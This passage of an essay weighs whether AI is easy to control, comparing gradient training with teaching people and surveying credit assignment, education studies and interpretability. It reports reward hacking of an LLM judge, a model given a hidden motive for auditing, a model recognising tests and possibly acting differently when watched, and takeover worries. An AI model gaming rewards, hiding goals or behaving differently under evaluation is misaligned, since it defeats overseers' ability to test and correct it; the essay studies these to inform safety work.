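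Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain why about 99% of the parameters a model runs on stay the same from one step of reinforcement learning to the next. About 99% of parameters have a non-zero gradient at each step, and training applies the changes to a high-precision master copy. But the model runs on a rounded copy, in which a parameter changes only if it moves by roughly 1/256 of its own size. For a parameter of 0.01, that is about 0.00004. A typical step is about 0.000003, so the parameter would need about 13 steps in the same direction before the rounded copy changed.

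Rounding may not be the whole explanation. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined five models trained from the same starting point with different data and reinforcement-learning methods. In one block of the network, about 58% of the parameters that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. They conclude that the pretrained model's structure steers the visible changes towards certain regions, and that rounding hides the smaller changes elsewhere.

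A single training step therefore adjusts nearly every parameter in the master copy but leaves most of those in the running model unchanged. The number of parameters that change is still a poor measure of how much control the developer has. Shenfeld and colleagues got the same performance with and without the unchanged parameters, and Morris and colleagues got most of the benefit by adjusting only 13 values.

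### Finer feedback

Developers can score each step of an answer instead of giving the whole answer a single score. This is known as process supervision, and it requires someone or something to judge unfinished work. Laboratories often use another language model as the judge. Karpathy described a case in which the score suddenly became perfect, even though the answers began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". Training had reinforced a string that the judge wrongly rated as correct. Adding that string to the judge's training data removes one such flaw, but he expected others to remain. He thought this kind of training might work for 10 or 20 training steps, but not for 100 or 1,000.

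A stronger model can supply feedback on every token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes a method in which a small model generates an answer and a larger one computes the probability it would have given each token. Training then moves the small model's choices towards the larger one's. Thinking Machines compares ordinary reinforcement learning to playing chess and hearing only who won, and its own method to having a coach grade every move. The developers of the Qwen models reported that this method scored 74.4% on a mathematics competition, against 67.6% for reinforcement learning, while using a tenth of the processor time. Because each token now has a definite target, most of premise 2 holds again. But the small model is trained to resemble the larger one, so the developer's control over it is limited by how well someone already controlled the larger model.

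Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, trained a model without the help of a stronger one. The model writes a program and receives feedback such as an error message. The same model then recomputes the probability of each token in its program with the feedback included in its input, and training lowers the probability of tokens that the feedback made less likely. In one example, the model wrote a function that listed the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was to leave out n. With that feedback, the model gave a lower probability to only a few tokens, where the mistake was.

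On a set of programming problems, this method reached 48.8%, against 41.2% for GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was a score, it used the model's successful attempts as hints about the failed ones. It scored 70.2% overall, against GRPO's 66.6%, though GRPO did better on biology with both models tested. The method assigns credit in more detail than a single score does, but it depends on the model's own estimate of where it went wrong.

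Other methods rely on cruder clues. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that adjusts how it assigns credit at each step of an agent's run according to how improbable the agent's response was compared with the run's average. An improbable step may be a turning point, but it may also have no bearing on the outcome.

According to Zhang, a more reliable method is to restore the exact situation before a step, try a different action and compare the results. Averaged over many repetitions, this gives an unbiased estimate of how much the action mattered compared with a specified alternative, given a specified way of continuing. A record of what happened can't replace this experiment. Zhang imagines an agent whose action always matches a hidden coin flip and always earns the reward. The record would look the same whether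 that action was on average better or worse than the alternative.

This supports Pope's emphasis on repeatable trials. But the advantage shrinks when the agent acts on live websites or deals with real people, because the developer can't return them to their earlier state, although it can reset the model.

### AI that keeps learning while it acts

Today's language models normally keep the same parameters while they answer. Byrnes expects the most powerful future systems to work differently, and in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* he describes a design closer to the brain. Such a system would learn a model of the world and use it to plan. An actor would choose actions, and a critic would learn to predict future reward.

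The usual rule for training a critic is temporal-difference learning. After each step, the critic's prediction moves part of the way towards the reward just received plus its own next prediction. Suppose the critic predicts 0.2, the step brings no reward, and the next prediction is 0.8. If the rule closes a tenth of the gap, the first prediction rises to 0.26. Because the step brought no reward, this correction rests entirely on the same critic's next prediction. Byrnes expects this cruder process to do most of the editing of desires, and he suspects that it explains why a person can keep a secret desire for years.

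He also objects that controlling everything a system perceives gives less control if the system can reach important conclusions by thinking alone, as a person can while staring into space. He adds that if the system learns from everything it does, reading a morning newspaper changes its parameters, so any earlier test result may no longer hold.

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have started a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn in this way, continuously and from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they are aiming for a system with a trillion parameters.

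Belrose held that any form of white-box optimisation is enough for the argument, and added that even with prompting alone, developers would be better placed than they are with people because they can run so many controlled experiments. They could also test continual learning by letting the system learn in various environments and watching what happened. Belrose accepted that such learning is less stable, but pointed out that instability damages abilities too, so critics would need a specific reason to expect it to damage alignment more, and in ways that testing would miss.

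Belrose's condition is easy to meet, since engineers commonly train critics by backpropagation too. But it guarantees only that credit is divided exactly among the parameters. The quantity being differentiated may still depend on a critic's estimate, so Byrnes's objection already applies in part to language models trained by reward, including those trained with PPO, which also uses a critic.

Byrnes and Pope disagree about how much continual learning will change a system after testing. Byrnes expects future AI systems to spend years learning unfamiliar jobs in an almost endless variety of settings, so he thinks the relevant question is whether their values could drift over that time. A developer could save a copy of such a system at any moment and run every experiment that Pope describes on it. The results would apply to that copy, while the system in use would keep learning from situations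 that the tests didn't cover.

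## What a teacher can and cannot change in a human learner

Premise 3 is indisputably right that a teacher cannot see a pupil's synapses, set their strengths, or calculate how changing one of them would affect behaviour. It is also right that a teacher cannot save a copy of a pupil before a lesson and return to it if the lesson goes badly.

Teachers also don't choose the rule by which a pupil's synapses change, and they control only a small part of what the pupil experiences. *Can Schools Change Religious Attitudes?* (Arold, Woessmann and Zierow, 2024) reports that high-school graduates in West Germany used to receive about 1,000 hours of religious education, more than four times their hours of physics. But at 14 waking hours a day, thirteen school years contain about 66,000 waking hours, so even religious education took up only about 1.5% of them.

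How much these limits matter depends on how a brain turns lessons, praise and punishment into changes in its connections, and on how much schooling changes people's values in practice.

### Credit assignment in the brain

The credit assignment problem also arises in brains. Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues explain in *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020) that it is hard to determine how changing one synapse in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, would affect behaviour, because the synapse belongs to a network with many layers. Backpropagation solves this problem in artificial networks, but researchers have long doubted that a brain could use it.

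In the toy network with two parameters, the slope for h was −2 × w2, so the backward pass used the same parameter that had carried the signal forwards. A brain would have difficulty copying this calculation because a synapse mainly carries signals in one direction. It would need a second connection running backwards, and some way to keep the two equally strong. *Adjoint propagation of error signal through modular recurrent neural networks* notes that there is no conclusive evidence that brains send errors back along the forward pathways.

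Feedback may not need to be so exact. In a method called feedback alignment, the backward connections have random strengths that never change. If the backward connection in the toy network had a strength of 1 instead of 3, the estimated slope for w1 would be −4 instead of −12, which has the right sign but is too small in size. A strength of −1 would at first push w1 the wrong way. The method can still work because the forward connections tend to adjust during training until the fixed feedback becomes useful.

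Lillicrap and colleagues argue that feedback connections could change the neurons' activity, and the size of the change could take the place of the error signal. In the toy network, h was 1 and needed to rise. Feedback from the output might push it to 1.2, and the connections leading into h could then strengthen in proportion to the 0.2 difference.

Some evidence suggests that brains represent errors. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* cites mismatch responses, activity that encodes errors, in humans, other primates, mice and birds. But a neuron that responds to an error doesn't necessarily receive a signal tailored to its own contribution. The best-known learning signals in the brain, such as dopamine, spread to large groups of neurons. In the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, MIT neuroscientist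 Mark Harnett calls learning from such signals inefficient because all the neurons get essentially the same one. A language model trained by reward has a similar problem when every token in a long answer gets the same score.

To find out whether neurons also get individual signals, researchers need to know what each neuron should do, and nobody knows this for ordinary skills. Valerio Francioni, who worked in Harnett's laboratory, gives the example of learning the piano. A recording could show which brain changes accompany the learning, but not how to alter the brain to produce a better pianist.

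Francioni, Tang and colleagues avoided this problem in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (2025) by inventing a skill. In each of six mice, they chose two groups of four or five neurons and used a microscope and a computer to link them to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in the first group turned the pattern towards a target angle, and activity in the second turned it away. The mouse received a sugary reward when the pattern reached the target. The researchers therefore knew which neurons helped and which hindered. The mice learned the task, mostly by reducing activity in the second group.

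Francioni and colleagues compared activity near each neuron's cell body with activity far out on its dendrites, the branches that receive signals from other cells. When the pattern was turning towards the target, the dendritic signals were relatively strong in the first group of neurons and relatively weak in the second. When it was turning away, the reverse was true. This happened in all six mice. A single broadcast signal would have affected the dendrites of both groups in the same way. In other mice, the researchers used light to switch on cells that inhibit the dendrites. The opposing signals disappeared, and the mice failed to learn.

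The study, published in *Nature* in February 2026, is the first direct evidence that the cortex sends neuron-specific error signals, but it does not show that brains use backpropagation. The signals followed whether the error was rising or falling, whereas classical backpropagation uses the error itself. Francioni and colleagues leave open how much the signals change synapses and how much they only guide activity at that moment. Switching on the inhibitory cells also made the recorded neurons less active overall, which may have contributed to the failure to learn. Learning rules modelled on the brain have yet to match backpropagation on image recognition and large-scale language modelling, according to the review *Local processors*.

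The experimenters were a little like teachers. They decided what would earn sugar, but the mouse already liked sugar, and its own brain supplied the signals to the neurons. Similarly, better credit assignment in a pupil's brain would make the pupil faster at learning whatever that brain treats as success, but it would not let the teacher decide what that is.

Pope described the brain's objective as a tangled mixture of predicting sensory input and activating its internal reward circuits. A teacher can act on that objective only through what the pupil sees or hears, such as a lesson or a gold star. A pupil who gets a star for tidy homework may come to value tidiness, or the teacher's attention, or may decide that stars are childish. A developer, by contrast, writes the loss and knows exactly what training will lower, even if the loss turns out to be a poor measure of what the developer wanted.

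### What a new textbook changed

A textbook reform in China provides an unusually clear test of how far schools can change political attitudes. Between 2004 and 2010, the government introduced new high-school textbooks, including one for politics that was openly meant to shape students' beliefs. Provinces switched in different years, and only for students just starting high school, so two students a year apart in the same province could study different books.

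For *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University who had started high school between 2006 and 2009. They measured how attitudes changed between year groups when a province switched to the new books, then subtracted the change between the same year groups in provinces that did not switch at that point. This method, called difference-in-differences, avoids confusing the books' effect with differences between provinces and age groups. It isolates the effect as long as nothing else affected one year group but not the next.

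Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery was less common, saw China as more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. The typical effect on these topics was 10 to 20% of a standard deviation. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves a student from the 50th percentile to between the 54th and 58th.

Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, the share of people who adopt a view because of the new book among those who would not otherwise have held it. The median rate was 8%. At that rate, if 60% of students would have held a view anyway, the book would persuade 8% of the other 40%, adding about three percentage points. Earlier research had put the persuasion rate of the American television channel Fox News at roughly 3 to 8%.

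The textbook did not have all the effects the government wanted. It had no statistically significant effect on students' sense of national identity or on their political activity. Their attitudes to protecting the environment moved slightly away from the government's aim, though this could have been chance. The government had also wanted more discussion in class and less memorising, but replacing the textbook across a province in a single year barely changed how teachers taught, judging by reports from students under the two curricula.

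Several results count against the possibility that the students were giving the answers they thought the authorities wanted. They answered privately, used the full range of the scales, and often rated official bodies poorly. The effect was no larger among more cautious students. Trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general did not rise, so the book had not simply made students more trusting. The students also reported investing less often in stocks and bonds, which fits their greater scepticism about markets.

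It is less clear how the result applies to other students. Peking University admits people who excelled at school, and they probably absorbed more of the book than most students would. But they also have a reputation for liberal views, which may have made them harder to persuade. Outside China, such efforts have sometimes backfired. Cantoni and colleagues cite Vasiliki Fouka's finding that American policies meant to assimilate German-Americans in the early twentieth century had the opposite effect. This supports Belrose's point that a teacher cannot be sure of moving a learner in the intended direction.

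### What happened when religion became optional

The German study covered adults, some of whom had left school decades earlier. Between 1972 and 2004, eight of West Germany's eleven states stopped requiring religious education and let pupils take a non-religious ethics course instead. Arold and colleagues used the same kind of comparison as Cantoni and colleagues, with data on up to 58,000 adults who had started primary school between 1950 and 2004.

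Adults who attended school after the change were 7% of a standard deviation less religious. On a bell curve, this would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 47th. They also prayed less, went to church less and were less likely to belong to a church. Arold and colleagues found no effect on trust, volunteering, voting or political leanings.

The effect of 7% of a standard deviation is an average over all pupils who were given the choice, because the data don't show who switched to ethics. If a quarter had switched and the reform had affected nobody else, the effect on those who switched would have been four times as large, at 28%. But the reform may also have affected pupils who stayed in religious education, since schools modernised it once it had a competitor. The effect of taking ethics instead of religious education therefore can't be calculated from this result.

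The study found no effect on ethical values, but pupils who left religious education still had lessons about values. It therefore compared two kinds of moral teaching, and doesn't show that moral teaching makes no difference.

The reform is an example of poor control. According to the usual account, pupils had begun to skip religious education to get free time, and the churches pushed for a compulsory alternative to make skipping less attractive. The policy then left people less religious on average. It also led to higher earnings and fewer children, which were not among its stated purposes.

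In both countries, the effects were real, lasting and modest. But each study compares one curriculum with another for children whose lives were otherwise much the same. The total effect of being raised and taught by other people must be far larger, since a child who never heard speech would not learn to talk. A change of textbook is closer to a round of fine-tuning than to a model's entire training, so comparing a 0.1 standard-deviation shift from one school subject with everything a network learns in pretraining would be unfair.

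### How much credit evolution deserves

In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes objects to premise 3 because, he argues, evolution deserves most of the credit for human kindness. He writes that crediting parents' methods with making adults kind sounds almost as absurd to him as crediting those methods with giving adults four-chambered hearts.

He accepts that adults can do great harm by starving children, isolating them or exposing them to lead, so upbringing could have much more power to damage a person than to improve one.

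Byrnes refers to research on heritability for his reasons, and much of that research comes from twin studies. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that differ between people. The standard model assumes that growing up together makes both kinds of twins equally alike. If r₁ is the correlation between identical twins on some trait and r₂ the correlation between fraternal twins, then

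- the share of variation due to genes is 2(r₁ − r₂), and
- the share due to the environment the twins have in common is 2r₂ − r₁.

Suppose the correlation for a trait is 0.5 between identical twins and 0.3 between fraternal twins. Genes then account for 40% of the variation between people and the shared environment for 10%. The other half comes from experiences the twins do not share and from errors in measurement. For most adult traits, twin studies attribute more of the variation to genes than to the shared environment.

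In this model, even a 10% share means that a child whose shared environment is one standard deviation above average would score √0.1, or about 0.32, standard deviations higher on the trait. That is more than the typical effect of the Chinese textbook.

Twin studies also can't explain why nearly everyone has some basic decency, because they explain only differences between people. Almost everyone has a four-chambered heart, for example, so genes and upbringing have hardly any variation to explain. Similarly, if almost every child learned from adults not to hit people, that teaching could be essential and still add nothing to the estimate for the shared environment. That estimate also leaves out the effect of a teacher who inspired one twin and bored the other, which counts as part of the environment they did not share. Low estimates for the shared environment are therefore consistent with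 Byrnes's view but don't establish it.

Belrose, who called the brain's reward system a crude white-box method, agrees that evolved drives matter a great deal and sees them as grounds for optimism about AI. The brain's reward signals must be simple enough for the genome to encode, and they are easy to trick, yet they reliably produce traits such as empathy. Belrose inferred that similarly simple rewards could align an AI system at least as capable as a human. Developers already use reward models far too complex for a genome to encode, so they may even be ahead of evolution.

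Byrnes thinks this gives developers little help. He guesses that the drives behind compassion and related feelings are simple enough to write down in hundreds of lines of pseudocode, but nobody knows what those lines are. He also argues that human feedback doesn't reproduce these drives, because a reward model learns the preferences of adults. For example, a reward model can learn which jokes people like without containing anything like the innate mechanism behind laughter, which he suspects involves hormones and little-studied signals in the brain's hypothalamus.

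Byrnes has since proposed one such drive, which he calls "Approval Reward" in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*. He describes it as part of the brain's reward function and thinks it plays an outsized role in social life, morality and self-image. He thinks today's language models have something like it, and that optimists and pessimists disagree about whether powerful future systems will. But in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he still describes the question of what code would give an AI good motives as unsolved.

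If people do have such a drive, evolution and teaching are partly compatible explanations. Praise works on a child who wants approval, and the adults around the child decide what to praise. The drive would explain why teaching works at all. Children in different places would still grow up with different manners and loyalties because adults teach them different things.

Belrose's comparison with the reward system also fits poorly with an emphasis on exact gradients. If broadcast signals such as dopamine helped to give nearly everyone empathy, then the right rewards can shape motives even when credit assignment is crude. The brain had well-suited rewards, refined by evolution over an enormous number of generations. Neuron-specific signals like those in Francioni's mice may have helped too, but nobody has shown that they help form motives.

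### What teachers have that developers may lack

Pope considered the objection that teachers have an advantage because people have thousands of years of experience in controlling one another and can expect other humans' values to resemble their own. He mostly accepted this, but guessed that AI was already roughly as easy to control as people. As evidence, he pointed out that GPT-4 spent nearly all its time working for OpenAI without pay, and cited research that had found its answers to moral questions fairly similar to people's.

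But similar answers are weaker evidence about a model than about a person. Byrnes points out that people imitate others because they want to, while a language model fresh from pretraining produces the text it predicts will come next. A child who repeats a kind remark probably wants to be kind, or at least to be liked. A pretrained model may produce the same remark only because similar passages usually continue that way. Later training changes how the model responds, but doesn't make its reasons the same as a child's.

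A teacher can also use their own mind as a guide. Teachers who remember being humiliated in class can predict fairly well how a pupil will react to a public telling-off, and they can explain a rule in terms that would have persuaded them when they were the pupil's age. Developers can give a model reasons too, but they can't rely in the same way on their own experience of learning from such reasons.

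Teachers and researchers also have a long record of how pupils turn out. Every teacher has met many adults who were once children, and researchers can follow the effects of a school reform into middle age, as Arold and colleagues did. No comparable record exists of how a model's behaviour changes over decades, because chatbots built on large language models have existed for only a few years and companies soon replace each model with another.

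The people in this record who were badly brought up lived among others who could restrain them, so some of education's apparent success may be due to neighbours, employers and the police. Pope himself observed that present societies depend on people having similar levels of intelligence, even if their resources differ. The record therefore offers little guidance about a pupil who becomes far more capable than everyone else.

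### The advantages that don't depend on gradients

Pope lists many powers that developers have besides computing a gradient. Developers would keep most of these if they had to train by trial and error, as in the experiments with evolution strategies, as long as they could still save and change the parameters.

| Developer's power | Without gradients | Nearest thing a teacher has |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the training data | Remains | A syllabus, for part of the day |
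| Choose what earns a reward | Remains, and can include scores that have no useful slope | Marks and praise, which depend on the pupil's own drives |
| Restore an earlier state | Remains | Nothing |
| Make identical copies | Remains | Nothing |
| Test in millions of situations | Remains | Exams and everyday observation |
| Alter internal activity while the system is working | Remains, but finding a useful change is harder | Almost nothing that is legal |
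| Fit a prompt to one system's internals | Only by trying many prompts | Knowing the pupil well |

Some of the remaining advantages are legal and economic. Pope noted that a researcher can lie to an AI system or threaten it without penalty, and can try prompts that would be risky to use on a person. He also gave the example of a $50 million process that gives perfect control over one individual. Using it on a single employee would make no economic sense, but it would be well worth the price for an AI system that the owner could copy.

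The Chinese reform shows how useful it is to be able to reset and copy a learner. Cantoni and colleagues needed a six-year rollout, a survey and a careful statistical method to estimate the effect of one textbook. To measure the same effect on a language model, a developer could make two copies of it, train one on the old textbook and the other on the new one, and ask both the same thousands of questions. The copies would be identical before that training, so the developer wouldn't have to adjust for differences like those between provinces or year groups.

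Even a perfectly randomised experiment on people would need about 1,570 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. A developer would still have to repeat the training several times, since the order of the data and other random choices can change the result. But each repetition could start from exactly the same model, whether the training used gradients or random trials.

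Developers would still be worse off without gradients, both in pretraining and in changing one behaviour while disturbing little else. But they can also choose a model's experiences, rerun its history and see how it behaves, and a teacher lacks all of these advantages as well as gradients. Education's imprecision is therefore weak evidence for the value of gradients in particular. Isolating their contribution would require comparing developers who have gradients with developers who have every other advantage but no gradients.

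Mass testing depends on someone thinking of the right test. A developer who tried something like the German reform on a thousand copies of a model could find out before release that it made them less religious. But they would learn about an unexpected effect, such as the reform's effect on how many children people had, only if the tests happened to include it.

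## Being able to change every parameter is not the same as understanding them

A developer who understood a network could predict its behaviour in situations nobody had thought to test. Belrose and Pope argue that developers can control AI without this kind of understanding. Much of the early argument over that claim was about what "white box" means, which Byrnes and Belrose debated at length in the comments on Belrose's September 2023 essay.

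### What makes a box white

Belrose called neural networks white boxes because people can read and write everything inside them. According to the essay, people can analyse and manipulate computer programs however they want "at essentially no cost".

Byrnes found the word "analyse" baffling. He gave the example of walking past a dumpster that contains a suitcase with millions of dollars in it. In a sense you can take the money at no cost, but you won't, because you don't know it is there. He described a trained model as a program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation, and said researchers spend months working out what tiny parts of one do. Belrose replied that running a gradient-based optimiser costs almost nothing and is sufficient for good-enough alignment. Although Belrose led an interpretability team, Belrose described its work as "icing on the cake".

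Byrnes then proposed a test case in which a software engineer is given a terabyte of compiled code, the machine instructions a computer runs, without the readable source code. The engineer can inspect every bit and step through the program as it runs. Byrnes predicted that most engineers would still say the file was closer to a black box.

Belrose accepted that the file would be very hard to mould into something useful. Someone would have to decompile it, and what they could prove about it would be limited by Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding what programs compute. Belrose argued that a network with a trillion parameters is different because a developer can fine-tune it to do many things. A developer who feared that the original model survived underneath could use the fine-tuned model to generate data and train a new network on that data from scratch, at considerable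 expense. The new network would have none of the old parameters, though it could still learn any bad habit that appeared in the data.

Byrnes answered that being easy to mould is almost unrelated to being a white box. A sealed box is still a black box even if it has many knobs on the outside that change what it does. An old thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as it warms and flips a switch. Anyone can understand it after a 30-second explanation, even if its dial is broken and it can only switch at one temperature.

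These cases separate four things that the phrase "white box" can run together:

| | Can people read every part? | Can they set every part? | Can they easily give it new behaviour? | Do they know how it works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled program without source code | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sealed box with knobs | No | Only the knobs | Yes | No |
| Thermostat with a broken dial | Yes | No | No | Yes |
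| Neural network | Yes | Yes | Yes, by training | Only in small part |

A network is easier to reshape than the program file because backpropagation computes a gradient, which gives the direction to change each parameter to lower the current loss. Without it, access to a billion parameters would be useless to someone adjusting them by hand. But the gradient is accurate only for a small step, and it contains no information about what a parameter does for any other purpose.

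Byrnes was willing to call a network a black box with two outputs, its predictions and its gradient, but he disagreed that those outputs are enough to make a very powerful AI safe. He later suggested dropping the terms "black box" and "white box" because their meanings vary between fields.

Belrose wrote that no complete description of a language model could be intuitive, because the model is too complex for anyone to hold in their head. Belrose compared it to a poem, in that different interpretations of its parts serve different purposes. Belrose added that interpretability had a poor record of aligning models compared with gradient-based methods such as human feedback. By this point the two agreed that nobody understood these models in detail, but disagreed about whether that mattered for safety.

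### Soares's objection and Pope's reply

Soares objected that having the weights is far from knowing what they do, but he did not think the gap was permanent. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* he wrote that people can probably work out what is going on inside AI systems, since a network is much easier to study than a brain. He worried that people who begin to see how a network works will notice waste and duplicated effort in its design, and can use this to build a more capable system. He expected this to happen well before anyone learned enough to align one. People would then understand AI in time only if they stopped improving it in the meantime.

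Soares also doubted that a first theory of how AI systems think would be good enough. Newtonian mechanics passed many tests but still failed at very high energies, and physicists could study the failure and revise the theory. He argued that a theory of AI would face its hardest test when a system first had a real opportunity to overpower people, and that there might be no second attempt.

Pope replied that white-box optimisation gives better control even if the person using it "has no idea how the system functions internally". This convincingly explains what he and Belrose meant, although their remark about analysing programs at no cost could be read as a claim about understanding.

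But Pope is comparing two kinds of optimisation, and the claim can be true even if both fail at the same task. Soares was asking whether the control is good enough for a system far more capable than any that developers have tested, and a comparison with black-box methods can't settle that.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), use the heading "Grown, Not Crafted" in *Resources for Chapter 2*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think AI systems are code, but so unlike handcrafted software that many of people's usual assumptions about human inventions fail. Belrose could accept that description, having written that gradient descent is better at alignment than a human designer is. Farmers, after all, have considerable control over crops they didn't design. The description leaves open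 whether complete access can be turned into understanding, and how far people can steer something they don't understand.

### A chip with every transistor exposed

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a processor to which they had complete access, the MOS 6502. It was used in the Apple I computer, and a nearly identical chip ran Atari's early games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the 6502 under a microscope, mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors and written a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and wire. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours" and analysed the chip with standard methods from neuroscience.

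The researchers already knew what a good explanation would look like, because engineering students learn it. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. Its arithmetic unit might then add two stored numbers and save the result, and the cycle repeats. The experiment tested whether the methods would lead someone to that explanation.

In one analysis, the researchers disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each of three games would still start. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. A few hundred mattered to only one or two games, because they do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, that only those games needed when starting up. A careless researcher might mistake one of them for a transistor specific to Donkey Kong.

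Other methods were misleading in similar ways. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though they had no direct role in setting it. A technique that reduces the whole chip's activity to a few patterns did better, identifying the chip's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. But Jonas and Kording could not work out the cycle of fetching, decoding and calculating from these results.

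They cautioned that a processor is not a brain, that they had recorded only the start of three games, and that newer methods might do better. They also thought that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they had made the chip repeat a single operation. AI researchers can design inputs of that kind for a network. People do understand this chip, so the failure was in the methods.

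The researchers could still predict what the chip would do with any particular input by running the simulator. Developers can do the same with a network. But running the simulator or the network doesn't give a general prediction that covers inputs nobody has run.

This supports Soares's point that access is not the same as understanding, but it is not evidence against Pope. Jonas and Kording could disable any part of the chip, but gradient descent needs a slope to follow, and an on-off switch has no useful one. They therefore had no equivalent method for turning Donkey Kong into another game.

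Research on neural networks has also produced misleading explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual analysis ran a huge number of statistical tests without correcting for chance results, so it found spots in the fish that seemed to respond to human emotions. At a 5% threshold, 10,000 tests on noise would produce about 500 false discoveries.

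According to Méloux and colleagues, several popular interpretability methods fail a similar check because they can generate plausible explanations of untrained networks, whose parameters are random. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and to test it against rival explanations.

### How much researchers understand in 2026

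The founders of this line of research took on a problem very close to Byrnes's problem of the program file. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes Elhage and colleagues, who compared the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped this might eventually reveal safety problems in models that nobody had built yet.

Two leading teams have since turned to less ambitious goals. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI go well. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic. That team had aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable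 components, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 18 months.

Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Models have misbehaved in ways that companies need to explain, and investigators often need to know what the model was computing when it acted. The reasoning that a model writes out before answering is the simplest evidence, but it is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a developer who reads only the text will miss more of what leads to the answer.

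The natural language autoencoder is one tool for looking further inside a network. It translates the network's activations (the numbers computed on the way to an answer) into English. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one copy of a language model turns an activation into text, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

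Reconstruction tests only indirectly whether an explanation is true. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out that the training does not explicitly reward explanations for being faithful, or even for making sense to a human reader. They found that the explanations became more informative anyway.

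For a harder test, Anthropic's researchers gave a model a hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. As with the microprocessor, they knew the right answer in advance. An auditor with the new tool, but without the model's training data, identified the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts. With other interpretability tools instead, it succeeded in less than 3%. The improvement is large, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time, even though the model showed its odd habits in many kinds of ordinary conversation.

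The same tool has revealed a weakness in mass testing. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, such as deleting important files, 16% of the explanations contained signs that the model had recognized the situation as a test, though it never wrote this down. In real conversations, the figure was under 1%. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, even a million tests may be misleading about how it will behave in use.

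Anthropic warns that the explanations sometimes invent details. A reader can check claims about the conversation against the transcript, but has no similar way to check claims about the model's reasoning. The tool also generates hundreds of tokens for each activation it translates, so monitoring a whole training run would take too much computation. Even so, Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

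Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, takes a much more hopeful view in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata now thinks that most neurons grow from one idea into neighbouring ones. For example, a neuron in a language model that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". Many researchers had believed that networks cram unrelated concepts into the same neuron, but Cammarata thinks they misread the evidence, including the standard example of a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

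In a preliminary audit of a language model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job. Only 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata presents the audit's findings as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how strong a response must be to count and on what counts as one job.

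Other researchers were less impressed. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Nanda found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture.

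Hilton's and Cammarata's figures can both be roughly right because they measure different things. A researcher can know what makes individual neurons respond without understanding what they do together, just as someone can know nearly every word in a contract and still miss what it commits them to. Cammarata accepts that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. To predict what a model would do in a new situation, a researcher would need to know how large numbers of neurons act together, and nobody yet knows this for a leading model.

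### Steering without understanding

People bred dogs from wolves for thousands of years before anyone knew what a gene was. Modern breeders can even predict their results with a formula that leaves genes out. Let S be the amount by which the chosen parents exceed the average of their population on some trait, and let h² be the trait's heritability, in the sense of the share of its variation that parents reliably pass on. The expected improvement R in the next generation is

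R = h²S.

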